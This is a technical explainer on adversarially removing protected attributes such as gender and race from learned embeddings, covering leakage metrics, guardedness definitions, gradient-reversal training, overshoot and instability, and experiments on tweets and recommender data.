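# Adversarial removal of protected attributes from learned representations, and what goes wrong when the removal is too tight

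## What does it mean to remove a protected attribute from a learned representation?

Machine-learning models turn what they process into lists of numbers called representations, or embeddings. A recommender system holds one for each user, a language model computes one for each sentence, and an image classifier computes one for each photograph. These representations often contain information about a person that nobody meant to include, such as gender, race or age. Attribute removal, also called concept erasure or attribute unlearning, alters representations so that this information becomes hard or impossible to recover. Some removal methods, when applied too strongly, move the representations closer together and make the attribute easier to recover than it was at the start.

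In *Making Users Indistinguishable*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained recommenders on MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings, and on a set of music-listening records. Their models represented each user as 16 numbers, trained to predict the user's choices when combined with a similar list for each film or track. The training data did not include gender. The team then trained a classifier on the numbers and genders of 10% of the users and had it predict the gender of the others from their numbers. On average, 68% of the predictions were right.

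Users with similar tastes end up with similar numbers, and taste correlates somewhat with gender. Retraining the recommender from scratch would not help, because the gender information comes from users' tastes and there is no gender column to leave out. Song and Shmatikov (2019), in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, found the same effect in other kinds of model. A network trained only to tell male faces from female ones also learned to recognise race, including races absent from its training photographs.

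Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, describe the parts of such a system for the case of tweets. An encoder takes a tweet and computes its representation, h. A task classifier uses h to predict y, the label for the main task, for instance whether the tweet is positive or negative. The protected attribute, z, is a property of the author that h should not reveal. An adversary is a classifier that learns to predict z from h while the encoder is still training, under a loss that rewards the encoder when the adversary fails. An attacker is a fresh classifier that someone trains after the removal is over, to see whether z is still recoverable. The two may have exactly the same design. They differ in timing: training can shape the encoder against an adversary, but not against an attacker that does not exist yet. (In the film recommender,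 a lookup table does the encoder's job: a user's number goes in and 16 numbers come out.)

An attribute has leaked if an attacker can predict it better than chance for people outside the attacker's training data. Elazar and Goldberg tested this on DeepMoji, a widely used encoder trained on 1.2 billion tweets to predict emojis. Attackers predicted the author's race from DeepMoji's representations with 84.7% accuracy, gender with 67.2% and age band with 67.1%, compared with 50% for guessing. The race labels were inferred from dialect and location.

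### Scoring an attacker

Accuracy, the share of correct predictions, means little without a baseline. The usual one is the majority baseline, the accuracy of ignoring the representation and always predicting the larger group. In the larger of the two MovieLens datasets, 4,331 of 6,040 users are men, so always predicting "man" is right 72% of the time, which is higher than the 68% above.

The 68% is still real leakage, because the test groups must have been close to equal in size, which puts the baseline at about 50%. After one of the removals that Li and colleagues tried on this dataset, a neural network attacker put practically every user into one class and was right 47% of the time. Among all 6,040 users, the same behaviour would have scored either 28% or 72%.

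A measure that avoids the problem is AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It applies to attackers that give each person a score s instead of a plain yes or no. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, write it as

AUC = P(s₁ > s₀) + ½ P(s₁ = s₀),

where s₁ is the score of a random member of one group and s₀ that of a random member of the other. A score unrelated to the attribute gives 0.5 whatever the sizes of the groups, and a perfect one gives 1. A value well below 0.5 also signals leakage, since reversing the ranking turns 0.2 into 0.8.

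Some of the same researchers repeated the film experiment in *Reproducibility Companion Paper* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025). On the larger dataset, a neural network attacker reached an accuracy of 0.76 and an AUC of 0.83. In the 2023 paper, the corresponding figures were nearly equal, at 0.749 and 0.746. This pattern arises when AUC is computed from yes-or-no answers, which discards the finer ranking, so the older AUC values probably understate what the attackers could do.

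### Fairness and privacy

People remove protected attributes for fairness or for privacy. Elazar and Goldberg motivate the fairness case with automated credit ratings, insurance prices and hiring, where decisions should not depend on race or gender. Deleting the attribute from the input is not enough when the rest of the input predicts it. The privacy concern is an attribute inference attack, in which an outsider who has the embeddings and knows the attribute for some people trains a classifier to infer it for the others. He et al. study a medical version, in which a hospital shares embeddings of chest X-rays so that others can build detectors for collapsed lungs. The same embeddings can reveal whether a patient had a chest tube, and therefore a history of invasive treatment that the hospital never agreed to disclose.

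A representation that reveals nothing about z would serve both purposes. Short of that, they call for different tests. In fairness the harm runs through a decision, so the thing to examine is the classifier that makes it. One common standard is demographic parity, which requires the same rate of positive decisions in each group:

P(ŷ = 1 | z = 0) = P(ŷ = 1 | z = 1),

where ŷ is the decision. A representation can leak and still pass, if the classifier makes no use of what leaks.

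A representation can also hide an attribute from simple attackers and still lead to unequal treatment. *LEACE* (2023), a paper on erasing attributes from embeddings, altered vectors computed from short biographies until linear classifiers could predict gender no better than chance. It then measured the gap between men and women in the share of people whose profession a classifier correctly recognised. The typical gap fell from 0.198 to 0.084, but refitting the profession classifier on the altered vectors raised it back to 0.158.

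Privacy depends on whether an outsider can recover the protected attribute from the representation, not on any particular decision made with it. The outsider can try several classifiers of any kind and may have other information about the same people. A privacy test therefore has to use the strongest attackers available, including non-linear ones, because passing against a weak attacker is very little evidence of privacy.

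### Three strengths of removal

The weakest goal is that one given classifier fails. If a(h) is its prediction, it does no better than the majority baseline:

P(a(h) = z) ≤ max(P(z = 0), P(z = 1)).

The guarantee covers that classifier alone. Another one, or even the same design trained again, may succeed.

A stronger goal is linear guardedness, under which every linear classifier fails. A linear classifier multiplies each number in h by a weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold, so that a flat boundary separates the groups. The proof in *LEACE* shows that linear guardedness holds exactly when the groups have the same average representation:

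E(h | z = 0) = E(h | z = 1), or equivalently Cov(h, z) = 0.

"Fails" here means that no linear predictor achieves a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, for any convex loss, including cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers. A linear predictor's average score in a group equals its score for the group's mean. Under a convex loss, replacing the scores in a group with their average never increases the expected loss, so a linear predictor can do no better than one that gives everybody in the group that average score. If the group means are equal, everybody gets the same score, which is a constant guess. If the means differ, adding a small slope to the constant predictor along the difference lowers the cross-entropy.

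The strongest goal is that every classifier fails, of whatever form. For this the groups need identical distributions and not just identical averages:

P(h | z = 0) = P(h | z = 1), or equivalently I(h; z) = 0.

The mutual information between the representation h and the attribute z is I(h; z) = H(z) − H(z | h). The entropy H(z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z) is the uncertainty about the attribute in bits, and equals one bit for two equally common groups. H(z | h) is the uncertainty that remains once h is known. If I(h; z) is zero, knowing h does not help predict z, and no further computation on h alone can change that.

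In *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022) put these goals on one scale by measuring how much the best classifier in a chosen family reduces uncertainty about z. A representation is linearly guarded if no linear classifier reduces that uncertainty at all. If the family includes every classifier, the measure becomes mutual information.

An example with two equally large groups and one number per person shows how the goals differ. Half the members of group A have the value −1 and half have +1, while group B is split evenly between −3 and +3.

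```
           -3      -1   0  +1      +3
group A             o       o
group B     o                       o
```

Both groups average zero, but their spreads differ. The classifier "above zero means B" is right only half the time, linear guardedness holds, and the number itself, used as a score, has an AUC of exactly 0.5. Yet the rule "further than 2 from zero means B" is right every time, and the mutual information is a full bit. A decision tree can separate the groups with two cuts, at −2 and +2.

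The picture also shows that a linear rule can predict the attribute better than chance despite linear guardedness. A single cut at +2 labels all of A and half of B correctly, which gives 75% accuracy. This is consistent with the theorem, which covers only convex losses, because accuracy is not a convex loss. He and colleagues give the same warning about AUC. Suppose every member of A sits at 0, while nine in ten members of B sit at −1 and the rest at +9. The means agree, but when people are ranked from low to high, a randomly chosen B member comes before a randomly chosen A member nine times in ten.

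Linear guardedness also does not always carry over to classifiers trained on the representation. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a linear classifier with two possible outputs cannot reveal a linearly guarded attribute. A linear classifier with more outputs can reveal it. For example, four clusters of people might each occupy one quadrant of a plane, with the attribute alternating from quadrant to quadrant. No straight line separates the two groups, but a four-way linear classifier can identify a person's quadrant, which reveals the attribute.

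Full independence from the attribute closes these gaps, but it is not enough. Saillenfest (2026) points out in *MUtE* that a function sending every input to the same point achieves independence perfectly but destroys everything else in the representation. A sensible definition must also specify what to keep. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) requires the representation to have zero mutual information with the attribute and, among all representations that meet this condition, to preserve the most information about the original input.

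That standard is hard to reach. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) called removal against non-linear attackers largely an open problem. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) found that earlier methods were still vulnerable to such attackers, though their own method does better.

### When the attribute and the task overlap

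Making a representation independent of an attribute limits accuracy on the main task whenever the attribute is correlated with the task's labels. Elazar and Goldberg built a dataset of tweets in which men wrote 80% of the positive ones and women wrote 80% of the negative ones. A representation that captures sentiment perfectly then carries at least 0.28 bits of information about gender, enough to predict it with 80% accuracy, even if it holds nothing else about the author. If the data has equal numbers of men and women, a classifier that gives both groups the same rate of positive labels can be at most 70% accurate, because it must mislabel some tweets to equalize the rates.

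A high attacker score can therefore mean either that the representation holds separate traces of gender or that the attacker is predicting sentiment and guessing gender from it. Elazar and Goldberg trained and tested their attackers on balanced data to rule out the second possibility. He et al. compute the highest AUC an attacker can reach from the task label alone, which is ½ + |β|/2, where β is the difference between the two groups in the rate of positive labels. For the 80/20 tweets that is 0.8. They use "conditional leakage" for what the representation reveals about the attribute beyond the label. They also prove that when the task and attribute are correlated, linear guardedness over the whole population and linear guardedness among people with the same label cannot both hold unless the representation loses its linear signal for the task.

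Even if a representation has zero mutual information with the protected attribute z, an outsider who knows the label y may be able to recover z from it. Suppose y and z are independent coin flips, and the representation is a single bit that is 1 when they differ and 0 when they agree. The bit alone carries no information about z, but combined with y it always reveals z. In the appendix to their paper, Elazar and Goldberg correctly argue that a guarded representation guarantees demographic parity on balanced data. They also claim that it guarantees equality of odds, meaning equal decision rates for the groups among people with the same true label. This example shows that the second claim is false, because a classifier that outputs the bit satisfies demographic parity but violates equality of odds as badly as possible.

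### During training or afterwards

A protected attribute can be removed during training or afterwards. Removal afterwards changes the stored embeddings directly, either by applying a formula to every vector or by adjusting the vectors until some loss is low enough. It leaves the original training process unchanged. Li, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Recommendation Unlearning*, note that companies generally prefer this approach for its flexibility, but that whoever does the removal often has no access to the training data. Without that data, the loss can't include the main task, and the best available substitute is a penalty for moving the embeddings far from their original values. Keeping the embeddings close to those values is only a rough guarantee that the recommendations stay good.

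When an attribute is removed during training, the encoder minimises a combined loss, task loss + λ × removal loss, where λ sets how much hiding the attribute counts relative to the main task. Because the training data is available, training can search for a representation that hides the attribute and still works for the task. According to the survey, the practical drawbacks are that the method interferes with the training pipeline and that the extra term can make training unstable or keep it from converging. Adversarial training is a method of this kind, in which removal counts as successful when the adversary fails to predict the attribute.

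## How does adversarial training push a representation to hide an attribute?

In adversarial training, the adversary a minimises one loss, while the encoder and the task classifier c together minimise another:

adversary: minimise L_adv = L(a(h), z)

encoder and task classifier: minimise L(c(h), y) − λ L_adv

L is normally cross-entropy, which equals −log p when a classifier gives the correct answer a probability of p. The removal loss is therefore −L_adv. Researchers often write the two lines as a single minimax problem, in which the encoder and task classifier minimise L_task − λ L_adv and the adversary maximises it. Because L_adv has a minus sign, maximising the expression over the adversary's weights minimises L_adv, which makes the adversary as accurate as possible.

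The method owes much to work on domain adaptation. Ganin and Lempitsky's *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) trained a classifier on one collection of labelled images, such as computer-generated house numbers, to work on an unlabelled collection, such as street photographs. Its adversary predicted which collection an image came from. In Edwards and Storkey's *Censoring Representations with an Adversary* (2015), the adversary instead predicted a person's gender or race, using census and hospital records. *Controllable Invariance through Adversarial Feature Learning* (2017), by Xie, Dai and colleagues, extended the adversarial game to attributes with many values and worked out its solution. In Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell's *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (2018), the adversary predicted the attribute from the model's final output instead of its representation.

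Recent systems still use the same objective. *FedAU2* (2025) applies it to user embeddings in recommender systems, and *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment* (2026) applies it to a model that scores job applicants.

### The gradient-reversal layer

A network trains by gradient descent. Software works backward from the loss, computes how much the loss would rise if each weight rose slightly, and moves every weight a little in the opposite direction. Standard software minimises one loss for the whole network, whereas here the encoder has to raise a loss that the adversary lowers. Ganin and Lempitsky solved this with a gradient-reversal layer between the two. One training step goes as follows:

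1. The encoder computes h. The task classifier receives it directly, and the adversary receives it through the layer, which passes it on unchanged.
2. The software adds the two losses with a plus sign, L_task + L_adv.
3. Going backward, the adversary's weights get their ordinary gradient, so the adversary improves.
4. The layer multiplies the gradient that reaches it by −λ and hands the result to the encoder.
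5. The encoder adds this to the gradient from the task and takes its step:

θ ← θ − μ (∂L_task/∂θ − λ ∂L_adv/∂θ),

where θ stands for the encoder's weights and μ for the learning rate. No real function has these properties, since one that returns its input unchanged has a slope of 1 and not −λ. Ganin and Lempitsky call the layer a "pseudo-function".

They also raised λ gradually, because the adversary's signal is noisy early in its training. They set λ to 2/(1 + exp(−10t)) − 1, where t is the fraction of training completed, so it starts at 0 and reaches 0.46 after a tenth of the training and 0.99 by the halfway point.

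*Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015), a later account of the method, has the layer multiply the gradient by −1 and puts λ in front of the adversary's loss instead. The recruitment model and *FedAU2* do the same. The encoder receives the same gradient from the adversary either way, but here λ also scales the adversary's own gradient, so under plain gradient descent a small λ also slows the adversary's training. Optimisers such as Adam, which rescale each gradient, largely cancel this effect.

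### Toward each other, and past

The direction of the push is easy to work out for a logistic adversary, which gives z = 1 the probability

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b))),

where w is a list of weights and b a constant. Its cross-entropy loss is −z log p − (1 − z) log(1 − p). The slope of this loss in p is (p − z)/(p(1 − p)), and the slope of p in h is p(1 − p)w. Multiplying the two gives

∂L_adv/∂h = (p − z)w.

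The layer turns this into −λ(p − z)w, and descent subtracts it. If h is itself adjustable, as in a recommender's lookup table, the adversary's part of the step is

h ← h + μλ(p − z)w.

The vector w points toward the region where the adversary predicts z = 1. For a member of group 1, p − z is negative, so h moves against w, toward group 0. For a member of group 0, p − z is positive, so h moves along w, toward group 1.

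The formula doesn't make the groups stop when they meet. Suppose h is a single number, group 1 is at +1, group 0 is at −1, and the adversary has w = 1 and b = 0. The adversary gives each person's true group a probability of 0.73, so one step moves each person 0.27 × μλ toward the other side. The table shows the result of a single step at different sizes, with the adversary's weights held fixed and the attacker trained from scratch.

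| Step size μλ | Group 1 | Group 0 | Adversary's loss | Adversary's accuracy | Attacker's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.31 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | +0.46 | −0.46 | 0.49 | 100% | 100% |
| 3.72 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 50% | 50% |
| 6 | −0.61 | +0.61 | 1.05 | 0% | 100% |

The attribute is hidden only in the third row. In the last row, the groups have moved past each other, the adversary misclassifies everyone, and the encoder's removal loss has its best value. But a newly trained attacker can still separate the groups perfectly by reversing the adversary's rule. This is why Elazar and Goldberg note that, on balanced data, an accuracy below 50% is as informative as one above it.

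Smaller steps do not help if the adversary stays fixed. When the groups meet at zero, the adversary's prediction p is 0.5 for everyone, but the push on each person is still half of w. Past that point the push grows, because |p − z| approaches 1 as the adversary's predictions get worse. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so the encoder can keep reducing its own loss forever by moving the groups further apart, each on the side the adversary assigns to the other.

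In practice the adversary keeps learning and eventually reverses its rule, which sends the groups back. A small calculation shows that this need not settle down. Let the encoder have one adjustable number m and place the groups at +m and −m, and let the adversary have one weight w. The adversary's loss is log(1 + exp(−wm)), and s = 1/(1 + exp(wm)) is the probability it gives to the wrong group. If both take a step at once,

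w ← w + μsm and m ← m − μλsw.

Substituting these into λw² + m² shows that each step multiplies that quantity by 1 + λμ²s². With infinitely small steps, the quantity would stay constant, so the pair (w, m) would circle around zero and the groups would pass through each other twice per lap. With steps of any finite size, the reversed gradient alone makes the pair spiral outward. A main task can damp this motion.

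### Aiming for uncertainty instead of error

Roy and Boddeti (2019), in *Mitigating Information Leakage in Image Representations*, argue that the encoder should make the adversary uncertain rather than wrong. In their example, an attribute has three possible values and the first is correct. The outputs (0.33, 0.17, 0.5) and (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) have the same cross-entropy, because cross-entropy depends only on the probability assigned to the correct value. But the first output is more informative, since it favours one wrong value over the other.

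In their version the adversary trains as before, but the encoder minimises L_task − λH(p), where H(p) is the entropy of the adversary's output. For two groups, H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p), and the push on h becomes

h ← h − μλ (w·h + b) p(1 − p) w.

This moves everyone's representation toward the adversary's boundary, where w·h + b = 0 and the push is zero. A large step can still overshoot, but the next push points back toward the boundary even if the adversary has not changed. In the one-number example above, small enough steps shrink m toward zero without changing its sign. Roy and Boddeti saw the same contrast in a toy game with one weight each for the encoder, the adversary and the task classifier. With the task weight held at zero, the ordinary objective made the other two weights cycle around the equilibrium, while the entropy objective brought them to rest.

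The formula does not contain z, so the encoder can also learn from people whose attribute is unknown. Only the adversary needs the labels.

In Roy and Boddeti's experiments, the entropy objective leaked less than the ordinary one. On photographs of 38 people lit from five directions, an attacker recovered the direction of the light 40% of the time with the entropy objective and 57% with the ordinary one, compared with 20% for guessing. Both versions identified the person 89% of the time. The 57% comes from an earlier experiment by Xie and colleagues, so differences in the attackers may account for part of the gap. When Roy and Boddeti trained both versions themselves on artificial data, the attacker's accuracy was 63% with the entropy objective and 70% with the ordinary one.

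An uncertain adversary is also not proof that the encoder has hidden the attribute. An adversary with w = 0 outputs the same probability for everyone, wherever the groups lie in the representation. Roy and Boddeti also state that, when the task and the attribute are independent, the best encoder makes the best adversary assign equal probability to each group. This is possible only if the groups are equally common. In a dataset where 72% of users are men, an optimal adversary that learns nothing from h gives everyone a 72% probability of being a man.

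The choice of loss also affects how strongly a good adversary pushes the encoder. If the adversary gives a member of group 1 the correct probability of 0.99, the reversed gradient has a strength of only 0.01 times w. Tzeng, Saenko and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Discriminative Domain Adaptation*, warn that adversaries often become this good early in training, so the gradient vanishes. Training the encoder on swapped labels raises the strength to 0.99 times w, but Ganin and Lempitsky tried this and saw no significant improvement. Tzeng and colleagues add that swapped labels cause oscillation when both groups' representations can change, because the adversary can reverse its predictions as soon as the encoder has adapted to them. A third option, which they call domain confusion, penalises the encoder for the distance between the adversary's output and 50/50. Its push is −(p − ½)w, which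 is still strong at p = 0.99 and falls to zero at the decision boundary, where p = ½.

### What an ideal adversary would guarantee

Suppose the adversary could compute any function of h and reached its optimum before every move of the encoder. Xie and colleagues show that it would then output the true probability of z given h. Its loss would equal H(z | h), the remaining uncertainty about z, and the encoder would be minimising

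H(y | h) − λ H(z | h).

The second entropy cannot exceed H(z), and it reaches that value only when h and z are independent. The groups then have identical distributions, which is the strongest of the three goals described earlier. The groups in the table cannot pass each other under these conditions, because an optimal adversary would immediately reverse its rule and lower its loss.

Whether the encoder goes that far depends on how y and z are related. If they are unrelated, as with a person's identity and the lighting of the photograph, both entropies can reach their best values together, and with a large enough model the solution is the same for any positive λ. If they are related, the two terms trade off against each other, and λ determines how much of the attribute remains.

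Zhang and colleagues prove a similar result for an adversary that receives only the model's output ŷ. If the adversary is optimal and its loss equals H(z), then ŷ is independent of z, which is demographic parity. If the adversary also receives the true label y and cannot get its loss below H(z | y), the model satisfies equality of odds. Neither guarantee covers the representation inside the model, where the attribute may remain.

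Their training rule also deals with a weakness of plain reversal. Let g be the gradient of the task loss and v that of the adversary's loss, both with respect to the model's weights. A step against g − αv, where α plays the part of λ, can still help the adversary if the task pulls harder in that direction than the reversed term pushes back. So they first remove from g its component along v:

step against g − proj_v(g) − αv.

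The remaining part of g is perpendicular to v, so a small enough step always increases the adversary's loss, by an amount proportional to α|v|².

"Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning" tests the method on census data, with a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Without adversarial training, the model wrongly predicted a high income for 2.5% of low-earning women and 9.2% of low-earning men. With it, the rates were 6.5% and 7.0%, and overall accuracy fell from 86.0% to 84.5%. The training was hard to get right. It required increasing α, the weight on the adversary's loss, over time while reducing the learning rate. The paper calls the method "often touchy" because poor settings quickly make it diverge.

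### Why practice falls short

A real adversary can represent only some functions. In the earlier example of two groups with equal means but different spreads, the best logistic adversary has w = 0, so the push (p − z)w is zero and the adversary does not change the encoder. Zhang and colleagues note that their proof also applies to restricted adversaries, but with a weaker conclusion. A linear adversary, for example, can rule out only a linear relationship.

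The adversary also gets too little training. Edwards and Storkey call it unrealistic to train the adversary to its optimum before each encoder step, so they alternate single steps of each. The two then have to be kept in balance, because gradients are weak when the adversary is too good and uninformative when it is too poor. Edwards and Storkey sometimes paused the adversary when its accuracy rose above about 90% and paused the encoder when that accuracy fell below about 60%, which sometimes helped.

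An undertrained adversary changes the game the encoder is playing. The encoder is supposed to move first, and the adversary to reply with its best weights. If the adversary has to commit first, the encoder needs to defeat only those weights, and swapping the two groups' representations is enough. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues, 2022) studies a form of this game in which the encoder only deletes a few directions from fixed embeddings. The paper's first version wrongly assumed a mathematical property that makes the order of moves irrelevant. In the corrected version, the directions are chosen first and the classifier second. In the opposite order, deleting the one direction that the committed classifier uses would be enough to win.

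Training is also difficult because each update to the encoder or the adversary changes the other's target. *Domain Adversarial Training* (Acuna, Law and colleagues, 2022) shows that, near an equilibrium, gradient descent with a reversal layer can fail to converge unless the learning rate is small. The more strongly the encoder and adversary react to each other, the smaller the rate must be. In a worked example with a strong interaction, the paper's formula gives a limit of about 0.0006 (the paper prints 0.0062, which is ten times too large). The paper replaces ordinary descent with a method that averages the gradient at the current point and the gradient one step ahead. This raised accuracy from 71.7% to 73.8% on a benchmark that transfers from rendered objects to photographs. The method makes training steadier, but it does not help a limited adversary detect more of the attribute.

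An attribute can remain recoverable from a representation even when the adversary fails to predict it. When Elazar and Goldberg trained an encoder to predict the sentiment of tweets while hiding the author's race, the adversary ended at 49.0% accuracy, which is chance. An attacker of the same design then reached 56.0% on the same tweets and 59.7% on tweets not used in the adversarial training. *PASS* (2025) found the same gap for every adversarial method it compared, with little leakage to the classifier trained alongside the encoder and significantly more to a new one. In *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026), the adversary's predictions became steadily less accurate during training, yet simple logistic regression could still recover much of the hidden information afterwards. The paper names limited adversaries and attributes correlated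 with the task as likely causes.

### The constant representation

Even against a perfect adversary, the encoder can minimise the removal term by mapping every person to the same point. The adversary can then do no better than output the size of each group, which gives it a loss of H(z), the highest an optimal adversary can have. The entropy version has the same solution, and so do losses that measure the distance between groups directly, since that distance is then zero. Edwards and Storkey noted this "trivial solution" when they introduced their objective.

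The adversarial term alone does not favour a representation h that hides only the protected attribute z over one that hides everything. To keep the encoder from hiding everything, Edwards and Storkey also used the task loss and, optionally, a penalty for failing to reconstruct the input from h.

In the earlier dataset of tweets, with its 80/20 split between men and women, a constant representation has a lower combined loss than one that captures sentiment perfectly and nothing else once λ exceeds about 3.6. This assumes equal numbers of men and women, with losses measured in bits. The sentiment representation has a task loss of 0 and leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty about gender, so its combined loss is −0.72λ. The constant representation has a task loss of 1 and leaves 1 bit of uncertainty, so its combined loss is 1 − λ.

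An encoder could do better than the constant representation by encoding some of the men's positive tweets as negative and the same share of the women's negative tweets as positive, so that both groups show equal rates of positive tweets. The representation would then reveal nothing about gender and still allow the maximum 70% accuracy. Its combined loss would be 0.88 − λ, which is only 0.12 bits lower than the constant representation's at any λ. The encoder also has to recognise an author's gender to know which tweets to change. Xie and colleagues' encoder receives z as an input, so it could make these changes directly. An encoder that receives only the tweet would have to learn to recognise gender while the loss also pushes it at every step to discard the signs of gender it needs.

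## Does a stronger adversary remove more?

A stronger adversary does not always remove more of an attribute from the representation. In experiments on tweets, Elazar and Goldberg tried enlarging the adversary's network, raising its weight λ in the encoder's loss, and training several adversaries at once. Most of these stronger adversaries removed less information about race than the standard one did, and none removed all of it.

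Their encoder was a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads a tweet word by word and outputs 300 numbers. For the sentiment task, they deleted the emojis from each tweet and trained the model to predict whether the emojis had been positive or negative. For the mention task, they deleted user names and trained the model to predict whether the tweet had contained any. The race experiments used 166,000 training tweets. The gender and age experiments used 160,000, from a collection covering 436 people. The adversary and the attacker each had one hidden layer of 300 units. All groups and labels were equally common, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

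The adversary ended near 50% in every experiment, but a fresh attacker did better:

| Task and attribute | Attacker, no adversary | Attacker, after adversarial training | Task accuracy, without and with adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4%, 64.7% |
| Mention, race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2%, 81.5% |
| Mention, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5%, 75.6% |
| Mention, age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 74.7%, 72.5% |

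Adversarial training removed more than half of the above-chance leakage in the sentiment experiment, but only about a sixth of the leakage of gender.

The encoder failed to hide the attribute even in the tweets it was trained on, so poor generalization to new tweets does not fully explain the leak. Elazar and Goldberg trained attackers on 90% of the training tweets and tested them on the other 10%. The attackers were right 58.1% to 64.3% of the time.

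To locate the leak, they combined parts of two models, an unprotected one trained without an adversary and a protected one trained against five. The unprotected LSTM with the protected model's word embeddings leaked race at 67.8%, while the protected LSTM with unprotected word embeddings leaked it at 59.3%. Most of the leak therefore came from the LSTM. Rare words also played a part. Tweets that nearly all attackers classified the same way contained rarer words than tweets on which the attackers disagreed, perhaps because training updates the embeddings of rare words too seldom to remove information about race.

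The gap was also wide for the six newer methods that *PASS* compared on motion-sensor recordings. On a scale where 0 is the accuracy of guessing and 100 is the accuracy reached on unprotected data, the methods' own adversaries scored between 0 and 18 at predicting gender, while newly trained attackers scored between 56 and 66.

### Size, weight and number

Elazar and Goldberg kept the attacker at 300 units and varied the adversary. They also repeated the race experiment on unbalanced data, where race and sentiment were correlated. The table gives some of their results, with leakage in percentage points above chance.

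| Adversary | Race leakage, balanced data | Race leakage, unbalanced data | Sentiment accuracy, unbalanced data |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.5 | 23.5 | 79.5% |
| Standard (300 units, λ = 1) | 6.0 | 10.6 | 76.8% |
| 500 units | 6.7 | 13.8 | 74.8% |
| 5,000 units | 6.2 | 19.4 | 71.5% |
| λ = 1.5 | 7.4 | 18.2 | 71.2% |
| λ = 3 | 10.2 | 12.0 | 71.5% |
| λ = 5 | not given | not given | 50.0% |
| Two adversaries | 7.4 | 20.8 | 70.6% |
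| Five adversaries | 4.8 | 8.6 | 71.5% |

Five adversaries gave the best result for race on both kinds of data, and this was the only setting that also beat the standard adversary on gender and age. It was close to the limit of what would train, since sentiment accuracy stayed at chance for the first five passes through the data. With ten adversaries, the model could not learn the main task.

The other attributes followed different patterns. An adversary of 8,000 units cut the leakage of gender from 8.5 points to 5.4. For age, the best size was 500 units. Adversaries of 5,000 and 8,000 units left 10.2 and 9.8 points of leakage, slightly more than the 9.4 points with no adversary. Making the adversary deeper, restarting it periodically, or waiting before passing its gradient to the encoder brought no further improvement.

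These numbers are noisy. On the unbalanced data, λ values of 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 and 3 gave leakages of 15.5, 10.6, 18.2, 12.1 and 12.0 points. Changing λ is unlikely to cause such an irregular pattern by itself. Chance variation in a test set of 10,000 tweets is only about half a point, so most of the irregularity probably comes from randomness in training. The paper gives one figure per setting, with no measure of spread. The standard adversary's 10.6 may have been a lucky run, which would make the stronger adversaries look worse than they are. The sweep is good evidence that strengthening the adversary does not reliably reduce leakage, but weaker evidence that it increases leakage.

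The 50% sentiment accuracy at λ = 5 does not show that the embeddings collapsed. The constant representation described earlier, in which the encoder maps everyone to the same point, would give that score, but so would an encoder whose outputs vary widely in ways unrelated to sentiment, or one that changes too fast for the task classifier to keep up. Elazar and Goldberg report neither an attacker's score nor the spread of the vectors for that run. On the mention task with gender, the same weight left task accuracy at 73.6%.

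Song and Shmatikov also found that giving the adversary more weight did not help. On one set of face photographs and a set of tweets, where the attribute was the person's identity, raising the weight hurt performance on the main task while the attacker's accuracy fell slightly or not at all. On another set of faces and a set of Yelp reviews, raising the weight made the attacker more accurate. They suggest that the adversary's term may overpower the rest of the training, which would make the censoring counterproductive.

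In some settings, more weight still reduces leakage. The model in *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* predicts the age of mice from gene activity while hiding attributes such as sex and tissue. Its adversary received five updates for every two adversarial updates to the encoder, and the weight ranged from 0 to 50. In most cases, the attacker's accuracy fell as the weight rose, though not at every step.

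Zhang and colleagues left open whether complex models need complex adversaries. They expected a very simple adversary to be enough when the task label and the attribute each have a few fixed values. That is plausible for their method, whose adversary receives only the model's final output. But a representation of 300 numbers can encode an attribute in many more ways, and a simple adversary can miss most of them.

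### A dispute over the leakage

Barrett, Kementchedjhieva, Elazar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* that the attackers had relied on correlations peculiar to one collection of tweets. For example, a word might be more common among the women in the collection without being more common among women in general.

They repeated the gender and age experiments and tested the attackers on authors who did not appear in the training data. After adversarial training, the attackers were right 53.7% of the time for gender and 53.5% for age. This was less leakage than in the original experiments, but the attackers still did significantly better than chance.

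Barrett and colleagues then applied the same attackers to other collections, including blogs, hotel reviews and two more sets of tweets. Accuracy was 48% to 53% except for age on blogs, where it was 55.1%. Attackers trained on the model without an adversary did no better, at 50% to 52%. Barrett and colleagues concluded that the leakage was specific to the original sample and would not bias the model's decisions on new data.

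Their criticism does not cover race, which they did not re-examine. The 59.7% accuracy reported earlier for Elazar and Goldberg's race attacker came from 166,000 tweets that were not used in the adversarial training, so the leakage extended beyond the training tweets. This doesn't establish that the attacker would work on another collection, because the new tweets came from the same corpus and their race labels came from the same automatic method. The leakage on the training data rules out the possibility that the encoder removed the attribute from its training tweets and merely failed to generalise, but it isn't evidence about other collections either.

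The transfer tests are also limited because Barrett and colleagues trained their attackers on the original tweets, not on the blogs or reviews. An attacker trained on tweets can fail on hotel reviews because men's and women's writing differs in other ways there, even if the representations of the reviews still reveal gender.

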